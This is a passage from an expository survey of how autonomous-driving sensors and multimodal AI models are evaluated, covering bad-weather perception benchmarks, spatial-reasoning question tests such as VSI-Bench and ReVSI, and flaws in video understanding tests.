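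Light from an object to a camera crosses the fog only once, so contrast falls with distance R as e^(−αR), where α is the fog's extinction coefficient, and small, distant objects fade first. With α = 0.02 per metre, contrast falls to 37% at 50 m.

Snowflakes intercept lidar beams, creating false points and hiding what is behind them. A film of water on the road reflects pulses away from the sensor, so parts of the road disappear from the scan. Black cars can disappear too, because dark paint may return little of the near-infrared light that lidar uses. Rain blurs camera images, wet roads add reflections to them, and snow covers the kerbs and markings that separate road from pavement.

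Darkness mainly affects cameras. Direct sunlight can saturate a camera's pixels and adds noise to lidar readings in the direction of the sun. Car radar has a wavelength of about 4 mm, hundreds of times the diameter of a typical fog droplet, so fog barely scatters its signal. *Open-Weather Robust 3D Detection via Dual-Critic Diffusion Alignment* (2026) uses radar for this reason, and because combining lidar with cameras often doesn't help when weather has badly degraded the lidar's measurements of shape.

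### Real bad weather

The ACDC dataset contains 4,006 photographs from Swiss roads, divided almost equally between fog, night, rain and snow. For *ACDC*, Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) drove each route again in clear daylight and used GPS to pair the images. Annotators first labelled what they could recognise in the bad-weather image, then used the clear one to label regions they hadn't been able to make out. Labelling took 3.3 hours per image on average.

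The table shows results for DeepLabv3+, a network that labels every pixel. The score is the intersection over union averaged over 19 classes, in per cent.

| Training images | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear daytime scenes from another dataset, Cityscapes | 45.7 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 42.0 |
| ACDC scenes in the same condition | 68.7 | 59.2 | 73.5 | 70.5 |

The second row shows that much of the information was still in the images and that the clear-weather network had failed to use it. Night remained the hardest condition even with suitable training. (Some of the gain may have nothing to do with weather, because training on ACDC also made the network familiar with its camera and with Swiss roads.)

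Accuracy in clear weather did not reliably predict accuracy in bad weather. HRNet was among the strongest networks on Cityscapes, with 80.4%, but scored only 35.3% on ACDC, behind older networks that had the same training. After training on ACDC, it scored 75.0% there, the best result. Training on both datasets gave 81.2% on Cityscapes and 74.8% on ACDC, so adding bad-weather images did not reduce its accuracy in clear weather.

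Unlabelled images were much less useful than labelled ones. Sakaridis and colleagues tried eight methods that adapt a network to new conditions without labels. The best raised an older network's score from 38.0% to 45.7%, while training the same network on just 100 labelled images gave 47.1%.

Real bad weather is expensive to record and impossible to control. *FogDrive* (2026) notes that researchers can't set real fog to a chosen density, which makes it hard to compare sensors at the same severity, so it offers simulated fog in graded steps. *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025), a survey, found that several popular datasets include night and rain but fewer identify fog, snow, glare or wet roads, so published scores may understate the risk. *Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (2026) uses a small dataset designed to fill such gaps, with five cameras and 25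 combinations of route and condition, including direct sunlight and complete darkness.

### Simulated faults in lidar

Robo3D tests 34 lidar models under eight corruptions at three severities. Three of the corruptions imitate fog, snow and wet ground. The others are motion blur, missing beams, interference from other cars' lidars, weak echoes from dark vehicles, and a change to a sensor with fewer beams.

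The effect depends heavily on the task. All seven detectors tested on KITTI kept at least 99.9% of their accuracy on wet ground, since losing points from the road doesn't hide the cars on it. They kept between 54% and 80% in snow, and between 56% and 78% with the sparser sensor. Interference had little effect on most of these detectors, but it sharply lowered the scores of some networks that label every point. WaffleIron, which had the highest score on clean data of 22 such networks, fell from 66.0% to 22.5%, while MinkUNet fell only from 62.8% to 58.3%.

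Kong and colleagues improved MinkUNet by mixing parts of different scenes during training. This cut its corruption error, measured relative to the original network, from 100% to 86.0%. Removing random points and varying the voxel size in further training lowered it to 83.2%. The augmentations that Dong and colleagues tried on detectors hardly improved robustness, so the benefit may not carry over from one task to another.

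### When one sensor fails

Dong and colleagues' own suite covers cameras as well as lidar, with 27 corruptions at five severities. Both suites call their altered datasets KITTI-C and nuScenes-C, so scores under those names may not be comparable. The table gives mAP on nuScenes for a leading detector of each type, averaged over the severities.

| Condition | BEVFormer (cameras) | CenterPoint (lidar) | BEVFusion (both) |
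|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41.7 | 59.3 | 68.5 |
| Fog | 32.8 | 43.8 | 54.1 |
| Rain | 25.0 | 56.1 | 66.1 |
| Snow | 5.7 | 55.9 | 62.8 |
| Strong sunlight | 41.7 | 54.2 | 64.4 |
| Camera noise | 15.0 | – | 64.4 |
| Camera motion blur | 19.8 | – | 64.7 |
| Lidar noise | – | 45.8 | 60.6 |
| Part of the lidar's view lost | – | 20.8 | 27.2 |
| Errors in correcting lidar for the car's own motion | – | 11.0 | 27.6 |

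The fused detector did best in every row, but it depended far more on lidar than on cameras. Camera noise lowered its score by about 6%, while losing part of the lidar's view lowered it by 60%, to 27.2, well below the 41.7 of a camera-only detector. The fused detector's cameras were working normally, but it had not learned to rely on them when lidar data was missing. *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) found the same imbalance in newer fused models, which lost more accuracy from corrupted lidar than from corrupted images.

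Adding a camera can even make a system worse. On KITTI, simulated fog reduced the average precision (AP) of Focals Conv, which combines camera and lidar data, from 85.9 to 44.6, while the lidar-only PV-RCNN fell only from 84.4 to 79.5. Moving the two sensors slightly out of alignment cut Focals Conv's score to 43.0. Both problems were smaller on nuScenes, perhaps because its training data include rain and its scoring is more tolerant of badly fitting boxes.

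The weather rows don't show which sensor works better in a given storm. Dong and colleagues altered the lidar points with physical models but the photographs with general image effects, like those in ImageNet-C. The two kinds of "snow" may not represent the same snowfall, and BEVFormer's drop to 5.7 may partly reflect unusually harsh image effects. They did check that performance in simulated weather was consistent with performance in real weather. The rows in which a single sensor fails don't require the two simulations to match.

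Newer suites test more combinations. *MultiCorrupt* (2024) applies several kinds of corruption to fused detectors on nuScenes, and *MSC-Bench* (2025) also tests systems that draw detailed road maps from sensor data. Dong and colleagues' suite is still used, for example in *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (2026).

### Cameras alone or several sensors

Carmakers disagree about whether an automated car needs lidar and radar at all. Tesla relies on cameras, while Waymo's robotaxis combine all three.

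Cost is the most obvious argument for using only cameras. Wang and colleagues priced a 64-beam lidar at about $75,000 in 2020, although lidar has since become much cheaper. A car needs cameras anyway to read signs and traffic lights, and people drive by sight, so images evidently contain enough information for most driving. A camera-only system also has no lidar to drift out of alignment, and its developers can focus on one kind of data. The detectors in the table date from 2022 or earlier. Depth networks have improved a great deal since, so newer camera-only detectors would probably score higher than BEVFormer's 41.7.

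The argument for several sensors is that they fail for different reasons. Suppose a camera system misses 2% of pedestrians and a lidar system also misses 2%. If their misses are unrelated, both miss the same pedestrian only 0.04% of the time. The benefit is smaller when one cause affects both. If a tenth of driving is in fog, and each system misses 11% of pedestrians in fog and 1% otherwise, each still misses 2% overall, but together they miss

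0.1 × 0.11² + 0.9 × 0.01² = 0.13%

This is more than three times the earlier figure, though still far better than either sensor alone.

The calculation assumes that the car responds if either system detects the pedestrian, but BEVFusion's results show that a network trained on both inputs doesn't necessarily behave that way. An extra sensor is a backup only if the system can work without the others, for instance because it has separate detectors or was trained with one input sometimes missing. A car that responds to either sensor also responds to the false alarms of both, so it can brake unnecessarily. In these suites, systems with several sensors withstand most single faults better than cameras alone. The results don't establish whether cameras alone are safe enough, because that depends on how much accuracy driving requires.

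### DriveBench

A multimodal model can give a plausible explanation for a driving decision without basing it on the image. In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) built DriveBench to test whether models' explanations come from the image. They asked 12 models questions about driving scenes from nuScenes, using clean images, 15 kinds of corrupted images, and completely black images. About 79% of the answers about the car's own movement in their original question set were "going straight", so they rebalanced the set.

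The table shows accuracy on multiple-choice questions about how a particular road user was moving. With three options, guessing would give about 33%.

| | Clean image | Black image |
|---|---|---|
| People | 93.3% | – |
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 59.5% |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5% | 58.5% |
| Qwen2-VL, 7 billion parameters | 59.0% | 56.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5, 13 billion parameters | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0% | 34.5% |
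| Phi-3 | 54.5% | 17.5% |
| Qwen2-VL, 72 billion parameters | 60.0% | 23.5% |

Four of the seven models did about as well without the image as with it. The questions included the camera's name and the object's position in its image, which together are often a clue to what a car is doing. LLaVA-1.5 answered "going ahead" whatever the image showed. Its score of 50.0% suggests that this was still the right answer to about half the questions after rebalancing.

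The other three models lost between 20 and 37 points, so they had used the image. A corruption test alone would have made the first group look more robust, because fog in an image doesn't affect a model that ignores the image. People's scores on questions about the car's own behaviour did fall under corruption, from 69.5 to 54.1 out of 100.

However, equal totals don't prove that GPT-4o ignored its images, since it might have answered different questions correctly with and without them. Its results on the behaviour questions are even less informative, because both scores (25.5% with images and 24.0% without) are close to the 25% expected from guessing.

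Xie and colleagues also mentioned the corruption in the question, asking, for example, about objects "in the snowy day". GPT-4o's accuracy fell for 14 of the 15 corruptions, by 13 points in the dark. With this wording, some models replied that they couldn't tell how the object was moving, which they rarely did otherwise. The scoring counts such a reply as a failure, but in a car it could be safer than a confident guess.

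These models date from 2024 or earlier, but the problem persists in some newer tests. *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (2026) found that six open-source models made confident driving decisions without an image and responded little when the weather in the scene changed. Neither study covers the strongest models of late 2026. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists possible remedies, including masking irrelevant parts of an image and combining the answers from the masked and original versions.

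*ObsDriveBench* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses real fog, rain, snow and darkness instead of artificial corruptions, with over 13,000 test questions about camera, lidar and radar data. The team improved a model by training it first on labelled examples in normal weather, then with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, in bad weather.

### What recordings leave out

Some models output a path for the car rather than only answering questions. Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *GWMDriveVLA*, tested ten families of these models on the same set of image corruptions, because scores on clean images are a poor guide to performance on degraded ones. In *RoboDriveVLM* (2025), a model's planned position three seconds ahead was 1.07 m from the human driver's on clean images and 1.49 m from it in the most severe simulated darkness. The share of plans that hit something rose from 0.59%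 to 1.14%.

Those collisions are hypothetical. The researchers compared the planned path with where other road users went in the recording, but a real driver might have braked to avoid the car, or the car might have corrected itself a moment later. The recording also doesn't capture how errors can grow. If a system drifts towards the kerb, its next image should show the road from there, but the recording only contains views from the human driver's path. A distance of 1.49 m from that path isn't necessarily dangerous, since there is often more than one safe way to drive.

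Average precision has a similar limitation, because it counts a parked car across the street and a child in front of the bumper as one object each, and usually scores each frame separately. Suppose a detector runs at ten frames a second and finds 90% of pedestrians in each frame, a recall of 90%. If its misses are independent from frame to frame, the chance of missing a given pedestrian for a whole second is one in ten billion. If it misses the same tenth of pedestrians in every frame, perhaps those in dark coats, the chance is one in ten, even though its recall is still 90%.

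## Question tests of spatial understanding

Multimodal models answer in words, so researchers can ask them how far apart two chairs are or which way to turn at a door. Most of these tests use videos of rooms because existing 3D scans of the same rooms provide the correct answers.

### From video frames to tokens

A multimodal model usually processes a sample of a video's frames. A two-minute video at 30 frames a second has 3,600 frames, so a sample of 64 includes about one in 56. An image encoder divides each sampled frame into square patches and computes a list of numbers for each patch. A small network then converts these lists into tokens, the units in which a language model handles text. A frame of 640 × 480 pixels contains 1,200 patches of 16 × 16 pixels. If the software merges the patches in groups of four, each frame becomes 300 tokens and the 64 frames become 19,200.

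Tokens usually encode a patch's position in the frame and the frame's position in the video, but not where the camera was or which way it pointed. If a chair appears on the left of one frame and a table on the left of a later one, they could be side by side or at opposite ends of the room, depending on how the camera moved in between. A model has to infer both that movement and the scale of the scene from the images. If its training mostly rewards correct descriptions, it may never learn to do this accurately, because describing a room seldom requires distances in metres.

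Zhu and Yu (2026), in *BEV3SR*, describe two further problems. The sampled frames may miss an object that was visible only briefly. Models also confuse the camera's left and right with those of the person in the question.

### VSI-Bench

*Thinking in Space* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) introduced VSI-Bench, a widely used test with over 5,000 questions about 288 videos of homes, offices, laboratories and factories. The videos come from three collections of 3D scans with labelled objects, so software could generate most of the questions and answers. People wrote the route questions, and reviewers removed or corrected questions that seemed wrong or ambiguous.

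| Type | Typical question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Object count | How many chairs are there? | Number |
| Absolute distance | How far is the kettle from the suitcase? | Metres |
| Object size | How long is the sofa's longest side? | Centimetres |
| Room size | What is the floor area? | Square metres |
| Relative distance | Which of four objects is closest to the television? | Choice |
| Relative direction | Standing by the sofa and facing the television, is the lamp to my left, to my right or behind me? | Choice |
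| Route plan | Which turns complete this route from the door to the sofa? | Choice |
| Appearance order | In what order do four objects first appear? | Choice |

Numerical answers earn partial credit. If ŷ is the model's answer and y the true value, the relative error is |ŷ − y| / y. The score is the percentage of ten limits (5%, 10%, and so on up to 50%) that are larger than this error. An answer that is off by 30 cm scores 30% when the true distance is 0.8 m, 80% at 2.5 m and 90% at 5 m.

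People averaged 79% on a sample of 400 questions, with unlimited time and viewings. They scored between 94% and 100% on counts, relative distance, direction, routes and order, so their errors were mostly in estimating measurements. The best model at launch, Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored about 45% on the full test. Seven of the twelve open-source models did worse than a rule that always gives the most common answer to each type of question.

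### Scores since 2024

Small models trained for spatial questions soon overtook the general ones. *Towards Visuospatial Cognition via Hierarchical Fusion of Visual Experts* (2025) reports 56.8% for a model with 7 billion parameters. *SpatialMind* and *SpatialSpeak*, both from late 2026, report 72.3% and 73.0%, close to the human average.

General models have improved less on this test. Gemini 3 Pro scored 60.5% in *ReVSI* (2026), and the newer but lighter Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 53.1% in *Space-X* (2026).

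Tests of the strongest models of late 2026 often use other question sets. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combined spatial questions from several existing tests and let the models run Python code. Gemini 4 Argon answered 71.6% correctly, GPT-6 Astra 69.4%, Claude Opus 5.5 67.5% and Claude Fable 62.0%.

These averages hide large differences between types of question. *Ropedia Xperience 2* (2026) asked 500 questions about 20 scenes. The table gives the percentage that each of three generations of OpenAI models answered correctly.

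| Question type | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 17.9 | 17.9 | 27.4 |
| Translation (change of position) | 41.7 | 42.9 | 50.0 |
| Rotation | 27.7 | 56.6 | 72.3 |
| Depth | 69.9 | 92.8 | 91.6 |
| Relative position | 77.1 | 90.4 | 92.8 |
| Height | 88.0 | 95.2 | 97.6 |
| All | 53.6 | 65.8 | 71.8 |

Scores on rotation questions have improved most since GPT-5, while scores on distance questions remain by far the lowest. *S-Agent 2.0* (2026) also reports that GPT-6 falls furthest behind other systems on absolute distance. Progress on this kind of test isn't steady, since the much older Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.2% on the same 500 questions.

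### Answering without the video

In tests by Yang and colleagues, the video seemed essential for answering VSI-Bench questions. Without the video, GPT-4o's score fell from 34.0% to 14.5%, and the strongest models generally did worse than if they had always given the most common answer.

But this kind of check covers only what a model can already answer, and a model trained on similar questions might learn their patterns. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* with a language model that received only text. They divided VSI-Bench into five parts and tested the model on each part after training it on the questions and answers in the other four. Its average score was 42.7%, compared with 24.7% before training. Without the videos, it nearly matched Gemini 1.5 Pro's score at launch.

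A model could use simple shortcut features in the text of the questions. More than half the counting answers were "2", and dishwashers vary so little in size that a model can answer with a typical size.

Models trained on similar questions about other rooms pick up the same shortcuts. Brown and colleagues trained a video model, LLaVA-Video-7B, on 10,000 questions made from VSI-Bench's templates. Its score rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it. A developer who measured only the first gain would probably have taken it for much better spatial understanding.

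Brown and colleagues then removed 54% of the questions, mostly ones with predictable answers, and released the rest as VSI-Bench-Debiased. On the original test, the trained model scored 57.1% with the video and 44.7% without it, a gap of 12.4 points. On the reduced test, it scored 48.7% with the video and 32.0% without it, a gap of 16.7 points. Removing the same number of questions at random left the gap at 12.4 points on average, so the gap widened because of which questions were removed. The model could still answer many of the remaining questions without the video.

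### How ReVSI changed the results

ReVSI found other faults in VSI-Bench. Some labels came from incomplete 3D scans, which missed objects plainly visible in the video or gave doors and windows impossible heights. The answers were also based on the whole video, even when a model saw only some of its frames. A sample of 16 frames showed the necessary objects for only 77% of the absolute-distance questions, 55% of the relative-distance questions and 37% of the appearance-order questions. With 64 frames, the figures rose to 97%, 92% and 79%.

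Yet Yang and colleagues had found that the number of frames made little difference to scores. This may be because models were guessing on many of the questions even when the sampled frames included the objects.

ReVSI has new questions about 381 scenes from five collections, with objects labelled by hand. It adds counting questions with different answers and omits distances under 1 m and questions about the order in which objects appear. It also has separate questions and answers for samples of 16, 32 and 64 frames and for the full video, so that every question can be answered from the frames supplied.

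The table compares four general models. The averages cover only the seven question types that both tests contain, so Gemini 3 Pro's VSI-Bench average is lower here than its published 60.5%.

| Model | Counting, VSI-Bench | Counting, ReVSI | Average, VSI-Bench | Average, ReVSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 45.3 | 60.1 | 57.2 | 60.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1 | 56.2 | 47.4 | 50.9 |
| Qwen3-VL, 32 billion parameters | 74.0 | 46.9 | 61.8 | 53.3 |
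| InternVL3.5, 38 billion parameters | 73.9 | 43.8 | 60.8 | 54.1 |

The two open-source models outscored Gemini 3 Pro on VSI-Bench but scored lower than it on ReVSI, mainly because their counting scores fell by 27 to 30 points. Always answering "2" scores 62% on VSI-Bench's counting questions, because more than half the true counts are 2 and that answer earns partial credit when the true count is 3. A high counting score on VSI-Bench is therefore weak evidence that a model can count.

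Some score differences between the tests don't reflect a model's ability. Most models scored higher on absolute distance in ReVSI, even though its distances are longer. This is because the same error in metres lowers the score less when the distance is longer.

The researchers also removed every frame that contained the objects in a counting question, which made the correct answer zero. People were always right. GPT-5.2 was right 74.0% of the time, Gemini 3 Pro 62.3%, and InternVL3.5 with 38 billion parameters 9.1%. Six models trained specifically for spatial questions scored between 0% and 8.1%. Such models are mostly trained on data made the same way as VSI-Bench, which has no questions whose answer is zero or one, so they may have learned never to give those answers.

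A test that replaces the video with black frames is harder to interpret. On questions about an object's size, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5, each with 8 billion parameters, scored about 65% with the real video. With black frames, Qwen3-VL scored 0.7% and InternVL3.5 scored 50.3%. InternVL3.5 evidently gave typical sizes for objects it couldn't see. Typical sizes alone could therefore account for most of its score with the real video, although this doesn't prove that it ignores the video.

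### Rotation and changes of viewpoint

Questions about direction often require a model to work out how a scene is laid out from a position where the camera never was. Yang and colleagues describe a case in which the camera panned right from a bed to a window. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered that a person should turn right to face the window, but the correct turn from the position in the question was left.

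ReVSI makes VSI-Bench's direction questions more varied by sometimes having the person face away from an object. Qwen3-VL with 32 billion parameters fell from 59.1% on the original questions to 34.0% on ReVSI's, hardly better than the 31.9% from always giving the most common answer. Gemini 3 Pro fell only from 60.8% to 56.0%.

MindCube tests how well models handle viewpoint changes, using a few still images. According to the research group Epoch AI, a model has to work out where objects are and how the scene would look after a movement, including parts not shown in any image. People score about 95% on a subset of its 21,154 questions. *Scaling Spatial Intelligence with Multimodal Foundation Models* (Cai, 2026) reports 85.7% for SenseNova-SI, a model trained on a large collection of spatial data. The same model scored 68.8% on VSI-Bench and 43.3% on MMSI-Bench, another spatial test. Scores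 on different tests aren't directly comparable, but a high score on MindCube doesn't guarantee a high score on other tests.

Other tests cover objects on their own. Epoch AI's *SpatialViz-Bench* page describes 1,180 computer-generated questions about rotating, folding, cutting through and moving shapes. People score only about 82% on these, so a model's errors are less surprising here than on questions about which side of a sofa a lamp is on.

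### Adding geometry to the models

One remedy is to give the language model features from a network trained to reconstruct 3D scenes. SpatialMind combines these geometric features with ordinary image features. SpatialSpeak instead trains its model to reconstruct scenes before training it to answer questions about them. In both approaches, the language model still has to learn to use the geometry.

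BEV3SR (November 2026) does much of the geometry outside the language model. It takes a video with a depth map and a known camera position for every frame, finds the objects, and places them on an overhead map. It merges repeated views of the same object into one record that lists the object's position, floor area, height, and the frames that show it.

If geometry alone can settle a question, ordinary software computes the answer from these records. For direction, let o be the point where the person stands, h the direction they face, r the direction to their right, and p the position of the object. Then

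distance ahead = (p − o) · h and distance to the right = (p − o) · r

For example, if a sofa is at (0, 0), a television at (0, 3) and a lamp at (2, 1), in metres, then the lamp is 1 m ahead and 2 m to the right of someone at the sofa facing the television. The answer is the same whichever side the camera filmed from. For questions about colour or material, the system selects frames that show the object and passes them to a multimodal model.

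With a 16-frame budget and no extra training, BEV3SR raised the score on part of VSI-Bench from 53.8% to 63.8%. On SQA3D, whose questions are about scenes seen from a stated position, the share of exact answers rose from 51.6% to 62.6%. The gain was only 2.8 points on ScanQA, which has more general questions about scanned rooms. Zhu and Yu supplied the depth maps and camera positions, which an ordinary phone video lacks. Replacing them with estimates would add errors like those in the depth tests described earlier.

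Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026) describe a system in *Thinking with Spatial Code for Physical-World Video Reasoning* that takes ordinary colour video, estimates a 3D box for every object, and writes each object's label, position, size and orientation as text. A language model with 4 billion parameters then answers questions from this "spatial code" and a written description of the scene, without processing the video itself.

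Before its language model was trained further, the system scored only 1.6 points higher than a multimodal model of similar size. When the researchers also supplied 2D boxes marking the objects, it reached 56.5% on VSI-Bench, slightly above the 55.0% they report for GPT-5. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct changes of viewpoint added about 3.5 points with or without the boxes.

Another approach uses an agent, a general model that calls tools to search the video and record what it finds. With this approach, Space-X raised Gemini 3.8 Flash's score on VSI-Bench from 53.1% to 66.4%. The model's score on route questions rose from 53.1% to 87.5%, while its score on object size stayed at about 73%. Its score on absolute distance improved by almost 10 points but reached only 40.0%.

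### Which gains carry over to new tests

ReVSI checks whether specialised training improved a model's spatial ability or only raised its scores on VSI-Bench. The table shows each trained model's gain over the model it started from, in percentage points, averaged over the question types found in both tests.

| Model | Main addition | Gain on VSI-Bench | Gain on ReVSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLM-3R | Geometric features | 27.5 | 19.3 |
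| Spatial-MLLM | Geometric features | 24.1 | 17.2 |
| VST | Spatial training questions | 25.4 | 13.8 |
| SpaceR | Reinforcement learning | 5.5 | −3.4 |

The models with geometric features kept about 70% of their gains, more than the other two. But this comparison overstates how much VLM-3R kept, because its starting model scored only 1.5% on ReVSI's absolute-distance questions. On the other six question types, VLM-3R kept less than half of its gain, which fell from 26.2 points to 12.5. The table therefore doesn't establish that gains from geometric features carry over better than gains from other kinds of training.

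Later systems also tend to score lower on ReVSI than on VSI-Bench. SpatialSpeak scored 73.0% on VSI-Bench and 62.8% on ReVSI, although the versions tested may have been trained on different data. *World As a Program* (2026), which has models reason over programmable 3D scenes, reports 69.7% on VSI-Bench for a 4-billion-parameter version and 66.1% on ReVSI for a 9-billion-parameter version. The larger version also scored 63.1% on VSI-Bench-Debiased.

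Methods that don't change a model's weights can't learn a test's answer patterns through training. *From Reasoning Failures to Composable Video Spatial Intelligence* (2026) describes one such method, CROSS, which raised scores by 4.3 points on ReVSI, 1.6 on VSI-Bench and 3.7 on STI-Bench. These gains are smaller than those from training, but there is no sign that they depend on VSI-Bench's faults.

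The clearest experiment on transfer to new scenes uses synthetic training data. In *FlowBench*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) generated 420,000 questions from about 10,000 simulated houses. Each question describes moving an object and asks about the result, such as whether a moved chair would hide a lamp. They tested the trained models on different simulated rooms and on real photographs of robots' worktables.

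| Model | Simulated rooms | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 35.8% | 37.6% |
| People | 64.2% | 77.2% |
| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion parameters | 46.9% | 42.7% |
| Same, after synthetic training | 76.3% | 59.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra, highest reasoning setting | 60.2% | 89.9% |

Qwen3-VL gained 29.5 points on simulated rooms and 16.9 on real photographs, so more than half the gain carried over. The gain on photographs was uneven, with accuracy in picking the three closest objects rising from 7.9% to 58.0% but accuracy in counting nearby objects falling from 38.2% to 29.5%. GPT-6 Astra did better than people on the photographs and slightly worse in the simulated rooms. The small difference in the simulated rooms means little, because people and GPT-6 Astra answered different subsets of the questions and the human score there rests on only 120 answers.

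All these tests show rooms or tabletops. Some of ReVSI's scenes come from the same collections as VSI-Bench's, so even if a model improves on both tests, that is little evidence that it would do better on a street, where distances are longer and most of the relevant objects move.

### Perception, reasoning or a faulty question

A wrong answer can mean that the model misperceived the scene, that it perceived the scene correctly but reasoned badly, or that the question was faulty. Checking questions by hand against the supplied frames, as ReVSI did, identifies the faulty ones, but it is harder to tell errors of perception from errors of reasoning.

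Yang and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Pro to explain its answers and sorted 163 errors by hand. They attributed about 71% to spatial reasoning and far fewer to unrecognised objects. But the model gave each explanation after its answer, so it may not describe how the model reached that answer. The spatial reasoning category also included misjudged distances and sizes, which could equally count as errors of perception.

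Giving the model correct information is a more direct test. Yang and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro answer relative-distance questions, first from the video alone and then with a map of the objects on a grid.

| Information supplied | Correct |
|---|---|
| Video only | 46% |
| Video and the model's own map, 10 × 10 squares | 56% |
| Video and a true map, 10 × 10 squares | 66% |
| Video and a true map, 20 × 20 squares | 78% |

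Replacing the model's map with a true one of the same size raised accuracy by 10 points, so misplaced objects caused that part of the error. A finer true map added another 12 points, probably because a coarse grid can't distinguish objects at similar distances. The remaining 22% of answers that were wrong must come from reasoning, faulty questions or the remaining coarseness of the grid. These figures are consistent with a sample of 50 questions, in which 10 points is only five answers, so the exact share of errors due to each cause is uncertain.

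In the maps, the model placed neighbouring objects at about the right distance from each other 64% of the time, but it never did so for objects at opposite ends of the room. It apparently worked out the layout of small areas but did not combine them into an accurate layout of the whole room.

Chen and colleagues conclude that perception is a critical bottleneck, which seems to contradict the earlier finding about reasoning. Much of the disagreement depends on whether judging a distance counts as perception. The boxes in their study were inaccurate, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of only 0.156 out of 1 on one dataset, even though a box needed an intersection over union of just 0.25 to count as correct. They also found reasoning errors, including cases in which a model analysed the positions correctly but then gave a final answer that didn't match its analysis.

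More reasoning in words doesn't reliably improve scores. Asking Gemini 1.5 Pro to think step by step lowered its VSI-Bench average by about 4%. A higher reasoning setting did raise GPT-6 Astra's FlowBench scores, by 5.6 points in simulated rooms and 1.5 points on real photographs.

FlowBench separates perceiving a scene from imagining a change to it. Liu and colleagues asked the same questions with a photograph of the result, so the model no longer had to work out the effect of the movement. On real photographs, this raised the accuracy of GPT-6 Astra by 3.1 points, Claude Fable 5.1 by 5.0, and the untrained Qwen3-VL by 13.0. Qwen3-VL was still wrong on about 44% of questions when the answer was visible in the image, so most of its errors came from misinterpreting what the image showed.

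## Tests of time, motion and physics in video

In tests such as VSI-Bench, the camera moves but the rooms stay the same. On a street, a system also has to work out how the scene is changing, such as whether a van is parking or pulling out. A single photograph rarely shows this, so a good test of video understanding should be hard to pass using only one frame.

### Questions that one frame can answer

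Many video tests don't meet this standard. If a test shows someone cooking and asks what they are making, one frame with a stack of pancakes gives the answer. *Revisiting the "Video" in Video-Language Understanding* (2022) found that single frames were often enough even for questions about complex events. In *Revealing Single Frame Bias for Video-and-Language Learning* (2022), a model trained on one frame per clip did surprisingly well. *Lost in Time* (2024) reported that models could solve tasks meant to test understanding of time in MVBench, a popular test, from a random frame or a video with its frames shuffled.

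Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) carried out the largest audit, *Video-Index*, which covered 115 multiple-choice video tests. They gave models a little information about each question, then gradually more. They counted a test as broken when a model with restricted information came within 5 points of a reference model, usually Gemini 3.5 Flash with 32 frames in order.

| Information available | Tests that broke at this stage |
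|---|---|
| Answer options only | 17 |
| Question and options | 13 |
| Also other questions from the test, with answers | 5 |
| One frame, or written captions of the frames | 27 |
| Shuffled frames, or a tenth of the clip | 15 |
| Never broke | 38 |

On 35 tests, a model that received no images matched the reference model. Some of these tests were so hard that the reference model was close to guessing, which made it easy to match. The problem affected 34% of tests from 2025 and 2026, compared with 19% of older ones. Song and colleagues suggest it increased because developers now use language models to write questions, which can leave clues in the wording.

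On the 51 tests with complete results for frame order, a model kept a median of 96% of its accuracy when the frames were shuffled. *What Happens When* (2025) had also found that LLaVA-OneVision kept over 82% of its accuracy across nine tests with shuffled frames. Most of the questions may not require perceiving the order of frames, so these results don't show that models are unable to do so.

### Reversed and paired clips

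If a clip of milk pouring from a jug plays backwards, the milk rises into the jug. Both versions contain the same frames, so only the order distinguishes them. *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026) describes 1,300 such pairs, mostly showing processes with an obvious direction, such as pouring and melting. The researchers removed the sound, which could also reveal the direction.

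A model can get the order of frames from the position codes that software attaches to them, rather than from the images. *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?* (2026) describes tests in which the images ran backwards while the codes indicated the forward order. Some models followed the codes, but Qwen3-VL mostly followed the images, naming the reversed event at 2.4 times the rate expected from guessing. Models also tend to report that an event happened in its usual direction, whatever the clip shows.

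Paired scoring makes guessing less useful. TimeBlind, a test described in *ORDO* (2026), asks the same two questions about both videos in a nearly identical pair, and the correct answers swap between the videos. A model that can't tell the videos apart gives the same answers for both, so it gets two of the four right. Random guessing gets all four right (1/2)⁴ = 6.25% of the time.

In the ORDO audit, two standard models that saw TimeBlind's video frames in shuffled order got all four answers right 6.7% and 4.2% of the time, close to guessing. TimeBlind therefore requires information about order, unlike most tests in the audit.

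### What frame sampling misses

Because multimodal models usually process only a sample of frames, they can miss short events. If an event lasts d seconds and the software takes r frames per second, the chance that at least one frame shows the event is

chance of catching it = d · r, up to a maximum of 1

Sampling a video at one frame per second gives a 20% chance of capturing an event that lasts 0.2 seconds. Five frames per second always capture it once, but one frame seldom shows which way something is moving. Capturing the event in two frames every time takes ten frames per second.

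Sampling an hour of video that densely, at ten frames per second, produces 36,000 frames, or 10.8 million tokens at 300 tokens per frame. Developers therefore often limit the number of frames. Most of the tests in Google's *Advancing the frontier of video understanding with Gemini 2.5* had a limit of 256. Over an hour of video, that is one frame every 14 seconds, and the chance of catching the 0.2-second event falls to 1.4%.

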